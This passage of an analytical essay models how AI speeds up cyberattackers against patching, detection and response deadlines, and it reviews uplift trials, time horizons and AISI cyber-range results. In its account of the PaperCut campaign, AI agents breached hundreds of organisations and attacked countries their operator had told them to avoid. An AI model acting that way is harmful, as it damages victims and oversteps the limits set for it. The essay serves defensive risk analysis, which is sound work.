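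If risk took three months to cross the threshold, a 19-day response would be fast enough until attackers worked almost five times as fast. Cutting off access took far less time than the repair, so a developer willing to suspend a model could cope with even faster attacks. However, the government forced the decision in this case. A company deciding for itself might hesitate to lose revenue over an uncertain threat, particularly with a flaw like this one, which by Anthropic's account gave users nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases and to monitor reports around the clock.

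For some attacks, no realistic response would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues accept that responding in a month is too slow if a failure would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and that their safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests. They leave fast threats as an open problem. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models, so for those models even slow attacks pose this difficulty.

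## Races against patching and incident response

In cyberattacks, the defender often sets the deadline. Attackers can use a software flaw only until the target installs a patch, and intruders can do damage only until the victim's security team shuts them out. A speed-up helps if it lets the attacker finish before the defender acts, so the same speed-up can be decisive against one target and useless against another.

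### Barriers, alarms and response times

Engineers who protect buildings have long treated barriers as a way to delay intruders until guards arrive. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), from Sandia Laboratories in the United States, turned this idea into a method that runs on a programmable pocket calculator. It uses the chance of detection and the times for delay, communication and response to calculate the probability that guards can interrupt a particular sequence of actions in time. In the version for personal computers, *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, "in time" means that the response force arrives before the intruders have completed their task.

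Delaying an intruder helps the guards only after an alarm has gone off. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military design handbook, therefore measures delay from the first point of detection, and the total should equal the guards' response time. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) show how to find the "critical detection point", the last point at which an alarm is still useful. Working backwards from the intruder's exit, they add up the times of the remaining tasks and compare the total with the response time, which is 100 seconds in their example.

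Suppose an intruder has to get through five stages of 45 seconds each. A sensor at the start of each stage works half the time, and guards need 100 seconds to arrive. Only the first three sensors give the guards enough time, so the intruder succeeds if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. An intruder who works 1.3 times as fast has the same chance, because those three sensors still give the guards enough time. At twice the speed, only the first sensor does, and the intruder succeeds half the time. At three times the speed, the guards always arrive too late.

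Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas of this kind for computer networks. The basic rule is

P > D + R

where P is the time a protective measure holds the attacker up, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to respond. Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection at all. The alarm takes a second and the robbers expect the police in two minutes, so they have 121 seconds.

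If AI makes the attacker c times as fast, P shrinks to P/c, and the defence holds only while c is below P/(D + R). If detection and response take two hours in total, a system that takes eight hours to break into can withstand any speed-up below fourfold, while one that takes two and a half hours fails at 1.25 times. Few organisations can know how large a speed-up they could withstand, because P is hard to estimate. Schwartau calls protection "unmeasurable" and recommends relying less on it and speeding up detection and reaction. AI strengthens the case for doing so, since any estimate of P from before attackers had AI is probably too high.

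When attackers face a fixed deadline, faster preparation can also make an impossible attack possible. Suppose that defenders in the hypothetical case redesign the target every nine months, and that each redesign makes earlier preparation worthless. Attempts that take 12 months never finish. If AI cuts them to six months and ten attackers start each year at random points in the cycle, the third who start within three months of a redesign finish in time. At p = 5%, they produce 0.17 expected successes a year. As preparation time falls below nine months, the number who finish rises gradually because the attackers start at different times. If they all started on the day of a redesign, it would jump from zero to ten.

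### A patching example

When a vendor releases a patch, the race starts at about the same time for everyone. Attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixes, while organisations need time to test and install it. According to DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026), Microsoft puts that time at 30 to 60 days for critical flaws in internet-facing systems. Installing the patch closes the flaw even if nobody has noticed the attacker, so staying hidden doesn't help an attacker who is late.

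If the time organisations take to install a patch is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, the share still exposed t days after the patch's release is exp(−t/30). The table compares this with a mean of 60 days and with every organisation patching on exactly day 30.

| Exploit ready after | Still exposed, mean 30 days | Still exposed, mean 60 days | Still exposed, all patch on day 30 |
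|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 12% | 35% | 0% |
| 31 days | 36% | 60% | 0% |
| 29 days | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| 5 days | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 day | 97% | 98% | 100% |

When the mean time to patch is 30 days, cutting the time to prepare an exploit from 63 days to five raises the share of systems still exposed when the exploit is ready by 72 percentage points. Cutting it from five days to one is a further fivefold speed-up but adds only 12 points. The second gain is smaller because it saves only four days, even though each of those days adds about 3 points, compared with 0.4 at day 63.

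When the patch date is fixed, the attacker's entire gain comes from finishing on day 29 instead of day 31. An organisation that has seen attackers get steadily faster without being harmed may therefore be close to the point where further speedups cause it serious harm.

Attackers' times also vary, which again lets more of them win. If the time to an exploit is exponentially distributed with a mean of 63 days, the exploit comes before the patch with probability 30/(30 + 63), or 32%, compared with 12% if every exploit takes exactly 63 days.

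The importance of the exposed share depends on the attacker's goal. For an attacker targeting one particular company, a faster exploit raises the chance of finding it exposed from 12% to 85%. An attacker who would accept any victim among 1,000 companies could already choose from about 120 with the slow exploit, so speed adds many more victims but hardly changes the chance of finding at least one.

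Some systems also never get the patch. DIGIT reports that Microsoft examined five leading flaws, and that 58% of the detections linked to them involved one made public in 2020. If every system were patched on an exponential curve with a mean of 30 days, practically none would still be exposed after so long. If a fifth of systems never get the patch and the rest follow that curve, 88% are still exposed after five days and 30% after 63 days. An exploit ready on day 5 then reaches about three times as many systems as one ready on day 63, rather than seven times as many.

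If an attacker has an exploit before the patch exists, every system is exposed. Having the exploit even earlier can't expose more systems, but it does expose them for longer. Each system is open to attack for 37 days on average if the exploit is ready a week before the patch, compared with 29 days if it is ready a day after.

### Time-to-exploit, hand-offs and dwell time

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has the longest public record of these intervals. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises over 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* has more of the earlier figures.

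| Measure | From | To | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit (mean) | Release of the patch | First use in an attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| Hand-off time (median) | First group breaks in | Second group gets access | Over 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 |
| Dwell time (median) | Intruder gets in | Somebody detects it | 11 days in 2024, 14 in 2025 |

A time-to-exploit of −7 days means that attacks begin, on average, a week before a patch exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose researchers produce the estimate, defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Zero-days have negative times and all other flaws have positive ones, so the average can fall because zero-days become more common, even if attackers get no faster. For example, if attackers exploited each zero-day 30 days before the patch and each other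 flaw 16 days after it, a rise in the share of zero-days from 37% to 50% would move the average from −1 to −7 days. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days.

The timing of the decline also makes AI an unlikely main cause. Of the 70-day drop between 2018 and 2025, 64 days had occurred by 2024. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit held by criminals or a state that Google believes was developed with AI. Earlier cases may have escaped notice, but Kutscher also doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

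Some criminals specialise in breaking in, then hand off access to others who carry out the theft or ransomware attack. The median time to hand-off fell more than 1,300-fold in three years. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026: Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds* (2026), Mandiant's researchers see this as a sign of closer collaboration between the groups. The first group might once have advertised the access on a forum, but it now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, a form of automation that doesn't require AI.

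The hand-off is also only one short stage of an intrusion. If an intrusion took five days from break-in to ransomware, removing eight hours would give a c of 1.07. A person may also start work much later than a 22-second hand-off suggests. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

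Dwell time, however, which ends when somebody notices the intruder, rose from 11 days to 14. Espionage cases and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities largely explain the rise. Both groups try to stay unnoticed, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Ransomware crews, by contrast, reveal themselves when they demand money. If AI let them finish in one day instead of seven, dwell time in those cases would fall by six days without any improvement in detection. A falling dwell time can therefore be bad news. SecurityWeek reports a drop from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, which may be partly due to more attackers revealing themselves, as well as to better defences.

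Even the organisations that found intruders themselves took about nine days to do so. For those that learned of the intrusion from someone else, the median rose from 11 days to 25. When detection takes nine days, attackers gain little from the speed AI adds, because an intruder who needs one day would still win at an eighth of the speed. Extra speed matters mostly against organisations that detect intruders within minutes or hours. Those organisations probably have less need to hire Mandiant, so its cases overrepresent races that the defender lost.

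### Exploitation in 2026

The 2026 figures come closer to showing an effect of AI. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is an annual rate of about 210, two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

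The researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. They suggest only as a possibility that attackers are using AI to compare software versions and study patches, because this is easier than finding unknown flaws. The number of flaws disclosed each month also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so the number exploited could have grown even if attackers had not become faster.

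In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent had found a flaw in BeyondTrust software by itself. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within seven. If patching took 30 days on average, 88% of systems would still be exposed on day four and 79% on day seven, so the later groups would have lost little by waiting.

If Google is right about the cause, the mean time-to-exploit could soon rise even though attackers are speeding up. In the earlier illustration, half the exploited flaws were zero-days at −30 days and half were known flaws at 16 days, so the average was −7. If AI cut the 16 days to four, and attackers exploited so many more known flaws that zero-days fell to a quarter of the total, the average would rise to −4.5. Reporting separate figures for zero-days and known flaws would avoid this confusion.

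Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. The company's own summary puts the median time from discovery of a flaw in the wild to its weaponisation at under 24 hours, and the time from disclosure to exploitation at under ten days. The first figure runs from discovery to a working exploit, not an attack, so it doesn't continue Mandiant's series.

As evidence for the second figure, Microsoft points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added over 110 flaws to its list of known exploited ones between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. The list contains only exploited flaws, so it shows how quickly a typical exploited flaw is attacked, not a typical flaw. Most flaws are never exploited, and their time-to-exploit is censored. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a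 researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI so far helps people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

*Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that intruders who have broken into a network can now use AI to find passwords, move between machines and steal data in minutes rather than days. Incident-response teams have to stop them within that time. However, Microsoft also says that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions, so the days-to-minutes figure describes what some attackers can do, not what the average victim faces.

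Patching can stop only some of these attacks. Attackers got in through public-facing applications in 24% of Microsoft's incidents, up from 15% a year earlier. Phishing rose from 7% to 23%, and patching doesn't prevent employees from giving away their passwords.

### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing, gives the clearest view so far of how fast a real attack can move with AI. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reconstructs the campaign from the attacker's infrastructure. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract hostile traffic, had been following the attacker's server since early July 2026.

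*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign by an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker. On 31 August the attacker used AI to develop and test exploits for two PaperCut flaws on a private copy of the software, while compiling lists of targets. AI agents then carried out most of the break-ins. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's server in under four hours, and had administrator rights over that victim's whole network two hours later. At one point the agents breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign compromised at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

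PaperCut's developer had released emergency patches in late August, after confirming that someone was already exploiting the flaws. Because this campaign wasn't the first to exploit them, a time-to-exploit statistic would leave it out, even though it may have done more damage than the earlier attacks.

Getting started in four hours probably wasn't what made the campaign so large. Suppose the remaining exposed systems were being patched at the rate assumed above, with a mean of 30 days. If the attacker had needed two days to get started, about 6% of the victims would have patched in time. A delay of ten days would have saved 28% of them, or around 125 of the 440 servers.

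The number of simultaneous attacks probably mattered more. A team that could breach only ten organisations a day would need 40 days to reach 395. By then, almost three-quarters of the initially exposed systems would have a patch, and early victims would have had weeks to warn the rest. When 11 organisations are breached in 26 seconds, the first has no time to warn the others. In a risk model, simultaneous attacks mainly raise the attempt rate, which the renewal argument covers, although each attempt is also more likely to succeed because it comes before the patch.

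The agents were less successful once inside the victims' networks. They harvested credentials from 280 victims but gained full administrator rights over only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3%. Gaining those rights took between 5 and 144 minutes. A security team that needed an hour to detect and respond would have been in time for the slowest of these intrusions but too late for the fastest.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, because ordinary scripts can also attack hundreds of servers at once and nobody knows how long this attacker would have taken without help. The agents also broke into organisations in Russia, China and other countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, which a careful person might not have done. Such mistakes are a real drawback of speed for a criminal who fears the local police.

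### Faster defenders

Defenders have AI too, and as in the race against detection, attackers gain nothing if both sides speed up by the same factor. Organisations would have to cut their mean patching time from 30 days to 2.4 to hold the exposed share at 12% if exploits took five days instead of 63. If exploits took one day, the mean patching time would have to fall to 11 hours.

That will be difficult, because AI can't shorten all the stages of defence either. Suppose 25 of the 30 days go on approvals and waiting until the system can go offline. Even if AI eliminated the other five days, the share of systems exposed to a five-day exploit would fall only from 85% to 82%. Attackers don't need anyone's approval to start. The largest gains may therefore come from changing procedures, for example by letting urgent patches skip the queue, which doesn't require AI.

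Organisations also have more flaws to patch, because monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026. If an organisation's share of them grew in proportion, Little's law implies that it would have to cut its patching time from 30 days to 14 to keep its number of unpatched flaws steady. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it falls. It advises security teams to report time-to-mitigate instead of the number of patches installed.

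AI that finds flaws for defenders adds to this load at first. Microsoft's security testers describe a patch as "also a disclosure", because it points attackers to the flaw it fixes. In an announcement about MDASH, a system of AI agents that looks for flaws and helps fix them, Microsoft argues that attackers have always had the advantage because code changes daily while security reviews happen at fixed times. If such a system finds a flaw before the software ships, users have no patch to install and there is no race, but if millions of people already use the software, the fix starts a new race that attackers may win.

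AI's benefit to incident response depends on which part of D + R it shortens. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* reports that Microsoft's AI defences have helped cut response times from hours to seconds. If detection takes nine days, cutting the response from four hours to a few seconds reduces the total by less than 2%. If detection takes a minute, the same improvement could stop even the fastest of the PaperCut intrusions. Automatic response therefore helps most at organisations that already detect intruders quickly, and would do little for most of the victims in Mandiant's records.

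Defenders sometimes act before attackers do. In May 2026, Google found an AI-developed zero-day exploit meant for a large-scale attack. Google thinks finding it may have prevented the attack; waiting for a patch would have been too late.

Defenders may also lose some of the head start that secrecy gave them. Developers of open-source software often keep a flaw private until the fix is ready. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, from only a rough idea of the problem. If a rumour is enough, attackers can start work before the patch exists, and installing patches faster can't recover that time. Developers would have to write fixes faster or keep the rumour from spreading.

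deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects that developers will eventually build AI into the way they write software, which will make code harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition will be a critical window of risk. This seems plausible for new software. Old systems that nobody updates will stay exposed however good the new code is, and attackers who have just become faster can work through them at leisure.

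## Measuring how much time AI saves an attacker

The calculations so far have assumed a compression factor, usually 2. A randomised trial could measure this factor by giving AI to half the participants and timing everybody on the same work. Several teams ran such trials in 2025 and 2026, but speed was rarely their main interest, and almost everybody ran out of time on the hardest tasks.

### RAND's trial of cyberattack skills

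*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial, which RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on security challenges, some of them novices and others with a technical background. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7.

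The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the share of novices who completed the chain by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, which is unsurprising in a trial of this size. If completion times are exponentially distributed and each person contributes one time, detecting a ratio of 2.2 takes roughly a dozen finishers in each group, and detecting a ratio of 1.4 takes almost 70. Each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, counting novices and technical participants together.

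Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer some of their questions, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The ratios therefore reflect both the time saved by AI and the time lost to its safeguards. An attacker whose model never refuses might save more time.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. A risk model should represent the extra motivation as greater patience rather than greater speed.

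### People who run out of time

Comparing only the people who finish can hide most of a speed-up. Suppose 100 people attempt a task without AI and 100 attempt it with AI, all with a 10-hour limit. Completion times follow an exponential distribution, and 20% finish without AI and 40% with it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Average time of those who finish | 4.8 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.05 |
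| Hours worked by everybody | 896 | 783 | 1.14 |
| Completion hazard per hour | 0.022 | 0.051 | 2.3 |

People who finish with AI are only 5% faster on average than those who finish without it, although the completion hazard is 2.3 times as high with AI. The two averages can't be far apart because both exclude anyone who didn't finish within the 10-hour time limit.

Comparing average times only among people who finish can even make AI appear to slow people down. Suppose a task has a 10-hour limit, half the people need four hours without AI and the other half need 16, and AI makes everyone exactly twice as fast. Without AI, only the faster half finish, and they average four hours. With AI, everyone finishes, half in two hours and half in eight, so the average rises to five hours.

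Timing only the people who finish can also exaggerate how much time AI saves. If everyone needs eight hours without AI, and AI cuts this to four hours for half of them but misleads the others so badly that they run out of time, AI appears to halve the time needed. This could plausibly happen in a trial where the AI refused many people's requests.

RAND's ratio of 2.2 is hard to interpret. If completion times are exponentially distributed and everyone has the same time limit, the people who finish take at most half the limit on average. Under those assumptions, if 2.2 is a ratio of average times, at least 98% of novices with AI would have had to finish. That seems unlikely, given how much the participants struggled. More probably, the times weren't exponentially distributed, the average mixed short challenges with long ones, or a few unusual participants shifted it.

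Survival analysis avoids the problem by keeping the people who didn't finish. Their times are censored, meaning we know only that they needed more than 10 hours. If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of finishers divided by the total hours worked by everyone, including those who didn't finish. That is 20/896 per hour without AI and 40/783 with it, which recovers the 2.3-fold increase. With this many finishers, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.9.

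The Kaplan–Meier method does the same without assuming a constant hazard. Its estimate of the survivor function starts at 100% and falls each time somebody finishes. If 50 people are still working and one of them finishes, the curve falls by a fiftieth of its current height. Someone who leaves after three hours counts as still working only until then. As with the arrests in Kaplan's data, this doesn't work if people leave because they are unusually far from finishing.

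Neither method can show what would have happened after 10 hours. If the hazards stayed constant, people would take an average of 45 hours without AI and 20 with it. But perhaps 80% of people could never have done the task without AI and 60% could never have done it with AI, in which case AI enabled more people to do the task but made hardly anyone faster. A 10-hour trial would look much the same either way. After 40 hours, constant hazards would mean that 59% of people without AI and 87% of people with it had finished, while under the other explanation the shares would stay at 20% and 40%.

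### Completion times in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports completion times and includes the censored participants in its analysis. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. They had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks on harmless materials. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion.

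AI saved a measurable amount of time on cell culture, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, a ratio of 1.45. The ratio is similar, 1.47, when comparing the groups' successes per day, counting only the days on which a person had not yet succeeded.

Hong and colleagues summarise the saving as six days, from 39.3 to 33.3, a ratio of only 1.18. These figures are restricted means, which count anyone who hadn't succeeded by day 53 as having taken 53 days. A restricted mean accurately describes what happened during a trial, but it makes a poor compression factor because it leaves out how much longer the slowest people would have taken.

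Even the 1.45 figure is uncertain. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat these times as a proxy for overall efficiency. They found no significant difference in restricted mean time for the other four tasks or the main outcome. If AI had no effect on any of these six outcomes and the tests were independent, there would be an 11% chance of at least one reaching the significance level of the cell culture result. Participants with AI also needed fewer tries to succeed at cell culture, a median of three instead of four, so part of the time saved probably came from repeating less work.

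Trials often report how well people do, not how long they take. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares results from earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks.

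An accuracy ratio is a compression factor only in special circumstances. If people can recognise a wrong answer and try again, and each try takes the same time, being right four times as often means needing a quarter of the time. If they can't tell right from wrong, they stop after one try with or without AI and save no time. The word "uplift" covers both results without specifying which quantity a study estimates, which may be why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term.

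A competition run by the training company Hack The Box comes closer to measuring a rate. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams using AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in three days as 958 teams without AI, and that the ratio reached 4.1 among elite teams. Counting tasks in a fixed period avoids the bias of timing only the teams that finish. However, teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been more skilled. With only 36 challenges available, the strongest teams could also run out, which would make the ratio too low.

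### Time horizons and simulated networks

AISI publishes cyber time horizons, which are easy to mistake for speed-ups. A cyber time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's test suite.

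The 16 minutes describes the task's difficulty, measured by how long an expert takes, not the model's speed. The model might need two minutes, an eighth of the expert's time, or an hour, almost four times the expert's time. The horizon also doesn't measure how fast a person works with the model's help.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the suite can no longer be used to find the task length at which such models begin to fail.

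The horizon is a better guide to the share of the work that AI can take on than to how long an attack takes, so a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months doesn't imply that attacks take half as long every 4.7 months. Suppose that half of the nine months of work in the hypothetical case consists of one-hour tasks and half of week-long tasks. Raising the horizon from 10 minutes to 20 would change little. Raising it from 30 minutes to an hour could let AI take on half the work, but further doublings would again change little until the horizon approached a week.

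AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI estimates in *AISI's How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

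The latest results are much stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

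This is a real duration, but to get the compression factor c, we have to divide the time people would need for the same network by it. If experts needed 40 hours, c would be about 7.5, and if they needed 100, about 19. Using the quickest of 12 runs also makes the model look faster than it usually is. If run times were exponentially distributed, the quickest would on average take a twelfth of the mean time. Real run times surely vary less than that, but an attempt rate depends on the average run.

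### Perceived and measured savings

Asking people how much time AI saves them is much easier than running a trial, but their answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Dubach (2026) notes that they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

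If they meant 20% less time, they believed the compression factor was 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84. If these factors applied to the whole attempt in the hypothetical case, a constant pool of ten attackers would make 12.5 attempts a year at the believed factor and 8.4 at the measured one.

That slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Converted into compression factors, the results are:

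| Group | Change in time with AI | c | Confidence interval for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Returning developers, later study | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| New developers, later study | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR thinks the later figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. So the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was.

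Self-reported speedups are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which suggests that they used part of the time saved on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

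People can also misjudge AI's help in the other direction. Over the weeks of the Active Site trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. So we can't apply a standard correction to people's own accounts of how much AI helped, including what captured attackers might tell investigators.

Even measuring time directly has become harder, because developers now start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait. If an agent runs for six hours and its user spends one hour on the task, both numbers are correct. The agent's running time affects how long an attempt is exposed to detection, while the user's time affects how many attempts an attacker can run in parallel.

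### Carrying a trial result into a risk model

Suppose an analyst accepts RAND's ratios at face value and applies them to the hypothetical 12-month attempt. The time saved depends first on which stages of the attempt the ratios cover.

| Speed-up | Work it applies to | Preparation time | c | Attempts per year, constant pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (novices) | All 12 months | 5.5 months | 2.2 | 22 |
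| 2.2 (novices) | Nine months | 7.1 months | 1.7 | 17 |
| 1.4 (technical) | Nine months | 9.4 months | 1.3 | 13 |
| 2.2 (novices) | Three months | 10.4 months | 1.2 | 12 |

RAND's participants solved security challenges, so the ratios don't include the time attackers spend choosing a target, finding money or waiting for other people. Hong and colleagues' Active Site trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

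The analyst then has to decide which participants resemble the attackers. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical people, while in the Hack The Box competition the elite teams gained most. These results may not conflict, since a chatbot that explains the basics helps beginners, and directing several agents at once takes some skill. But an analyst can't take a ratio from one kind of user and apply it to another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that truly representative participants are probably impossible to recruit for such a study. It suggests starting with at least 100 people in the AI group to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. With 100 people, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no success.

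The model version matters at least as much. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that Claude Code, an AI agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Human participants with AI chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. For someone who would still be stuck after eight hours, the speed-up on those challenges is at least eightfold. The ratios of 2.2 and 1.4 therefore describe the chatbots of 2025, which agents had already outperformed before RAND published the results.

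Attackers don't always have the newest model, however. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks in mid-2026. An analyst should therefore state which model the attackers are using and when. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such trials, describes shared task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure as emerging solutions. Repeating the same tasks with each new model would at least show how quickly a measured ratio goes out of date.

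Finally, conditions in a trial are usually easier than in a real attack. AISI's ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose a break-in takes ten hours on a range, and AI cuts this to one. On a defended network, an attacker might need another ten hours of waiting and checking to avoid being noticed. If AI can't shorten those, the attempt falls from 20 hours to 11, a 1.8-fold speed-up instead of tenfold. An attacker who skips the precautions keeps the tenfold speed-up but is more likely to be caught.

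Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges. Such tests could record how long the attacker takes and when the defender notices. Estimating the chance of escape requires both times, and a test on an undefended network can measure only the first.

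## Combining the effects without counting a speed-up twice

Faster preparation lets persistent attackers try more often and leaves police less time to stop each attempt. Multiplying the two effects overstates the rise in successful attacks, because arrests also affect how often attackers start.

### Attempts and arrests in one model

Suppose the hypothetical case always has ten attackers. An attempt takes exactly T years if nobody intervenes, and the detection hazard δ is 1 per year. Anyone who completes an attempt starts another, and a newcomer immediately replaces anyone the police arrest.

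As before, an attempt reaches completion with probability exp(−δT). Its average length, counting attempts that arrests cut short, is (1 − exp(−δT))/δ. Dividing the first by the second gives

completed attempts per place per year = δ/(exp(δT) − 1)

This is 0.58 when T is 12 months and 1.54 when AI cuts T to six. In *First Passage Under Restart*, Pal and Reuveni (2016) derive a general formula for the average time to finish a task when random interruptions keep sending it back to the beginning. One of their examples is a search party that bad weather forces back to base. When T is fixed, their formula gives (exp(δT) − 1)/δ, so the average time between completed attempts per place falls from 1.72 years to 0.65.

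| Ten places, per year | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts started | 15.8 | 25.4 | 1.61 |
| Arrests | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Attempts completed | 5.8 | 15.4 | 2.65 |
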